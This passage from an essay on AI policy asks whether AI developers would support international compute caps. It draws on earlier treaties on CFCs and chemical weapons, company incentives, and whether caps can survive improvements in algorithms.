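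The second objection is that governments make treaties, so companies' views may matter little. The biological protocol would probably have failed even with drug makers' support, and governments will want AI for their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. The predictions therefore cover only what companies will support, not whether a treaty will succeed. Companies' support still matters when a government is divided, as it did when the US Senate voted on the chemical treaty.

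AI also differs from the earlier cases because some of the industry's leaders say they fear their own product, whereas DuPont's managers did not expect CFCs to escape human control. That fear could make a company accept a limit that would otherwise be bad for business. In the invented example, the treaty cut a firm's earnings from 100 to 85. If the treaty also removed a risk above 15% of a disaster that would wipe out the firm, the firm would gain from it even without the threat of a domestic rule.

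This does not remove the competitive problem, because a company that holds back alone bears the full burden while its rivals keep creating the risk. Such a company could sensibly ask for limits on everyone and do much less by itself. Anthropic has done roughly that, although its six-week training delay was a real sacrifice. A company might also prefer to beat its rivals. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". A developer that thought it could stop its rivals this way, an option DuPont never had, would have less need of a treaty.

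We could learn more about these motives if acting on a company's safety concerns would reduce its earnings. The clearest sign of sincere fear would be a leading developer supporting a hard cap that it knew would stop its own next model but not a competitor's current one.

The last objection is that better algorithms will erode any compute cap. Governments could respond by lowering the cap on a fixed schedule, as they did with CFCs, or by measuring capability directly. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn 2026) presents Jakub Pachocki's perplexity measure as a possible basis for a coordinated slowdown, although developers could game it. Nobody can know years ahead how fast algorithms will improve, so governments that choose a schedule would need the power to speed up the cuts, as the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure allows.

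A developer that expects rapid progress in algorithms might accept a fixed compute cap because the cap would soon stop limiting what its models can do. Supporting a cap that regulators could tighten would be much stronger evidence that the developer was willing to be limited.
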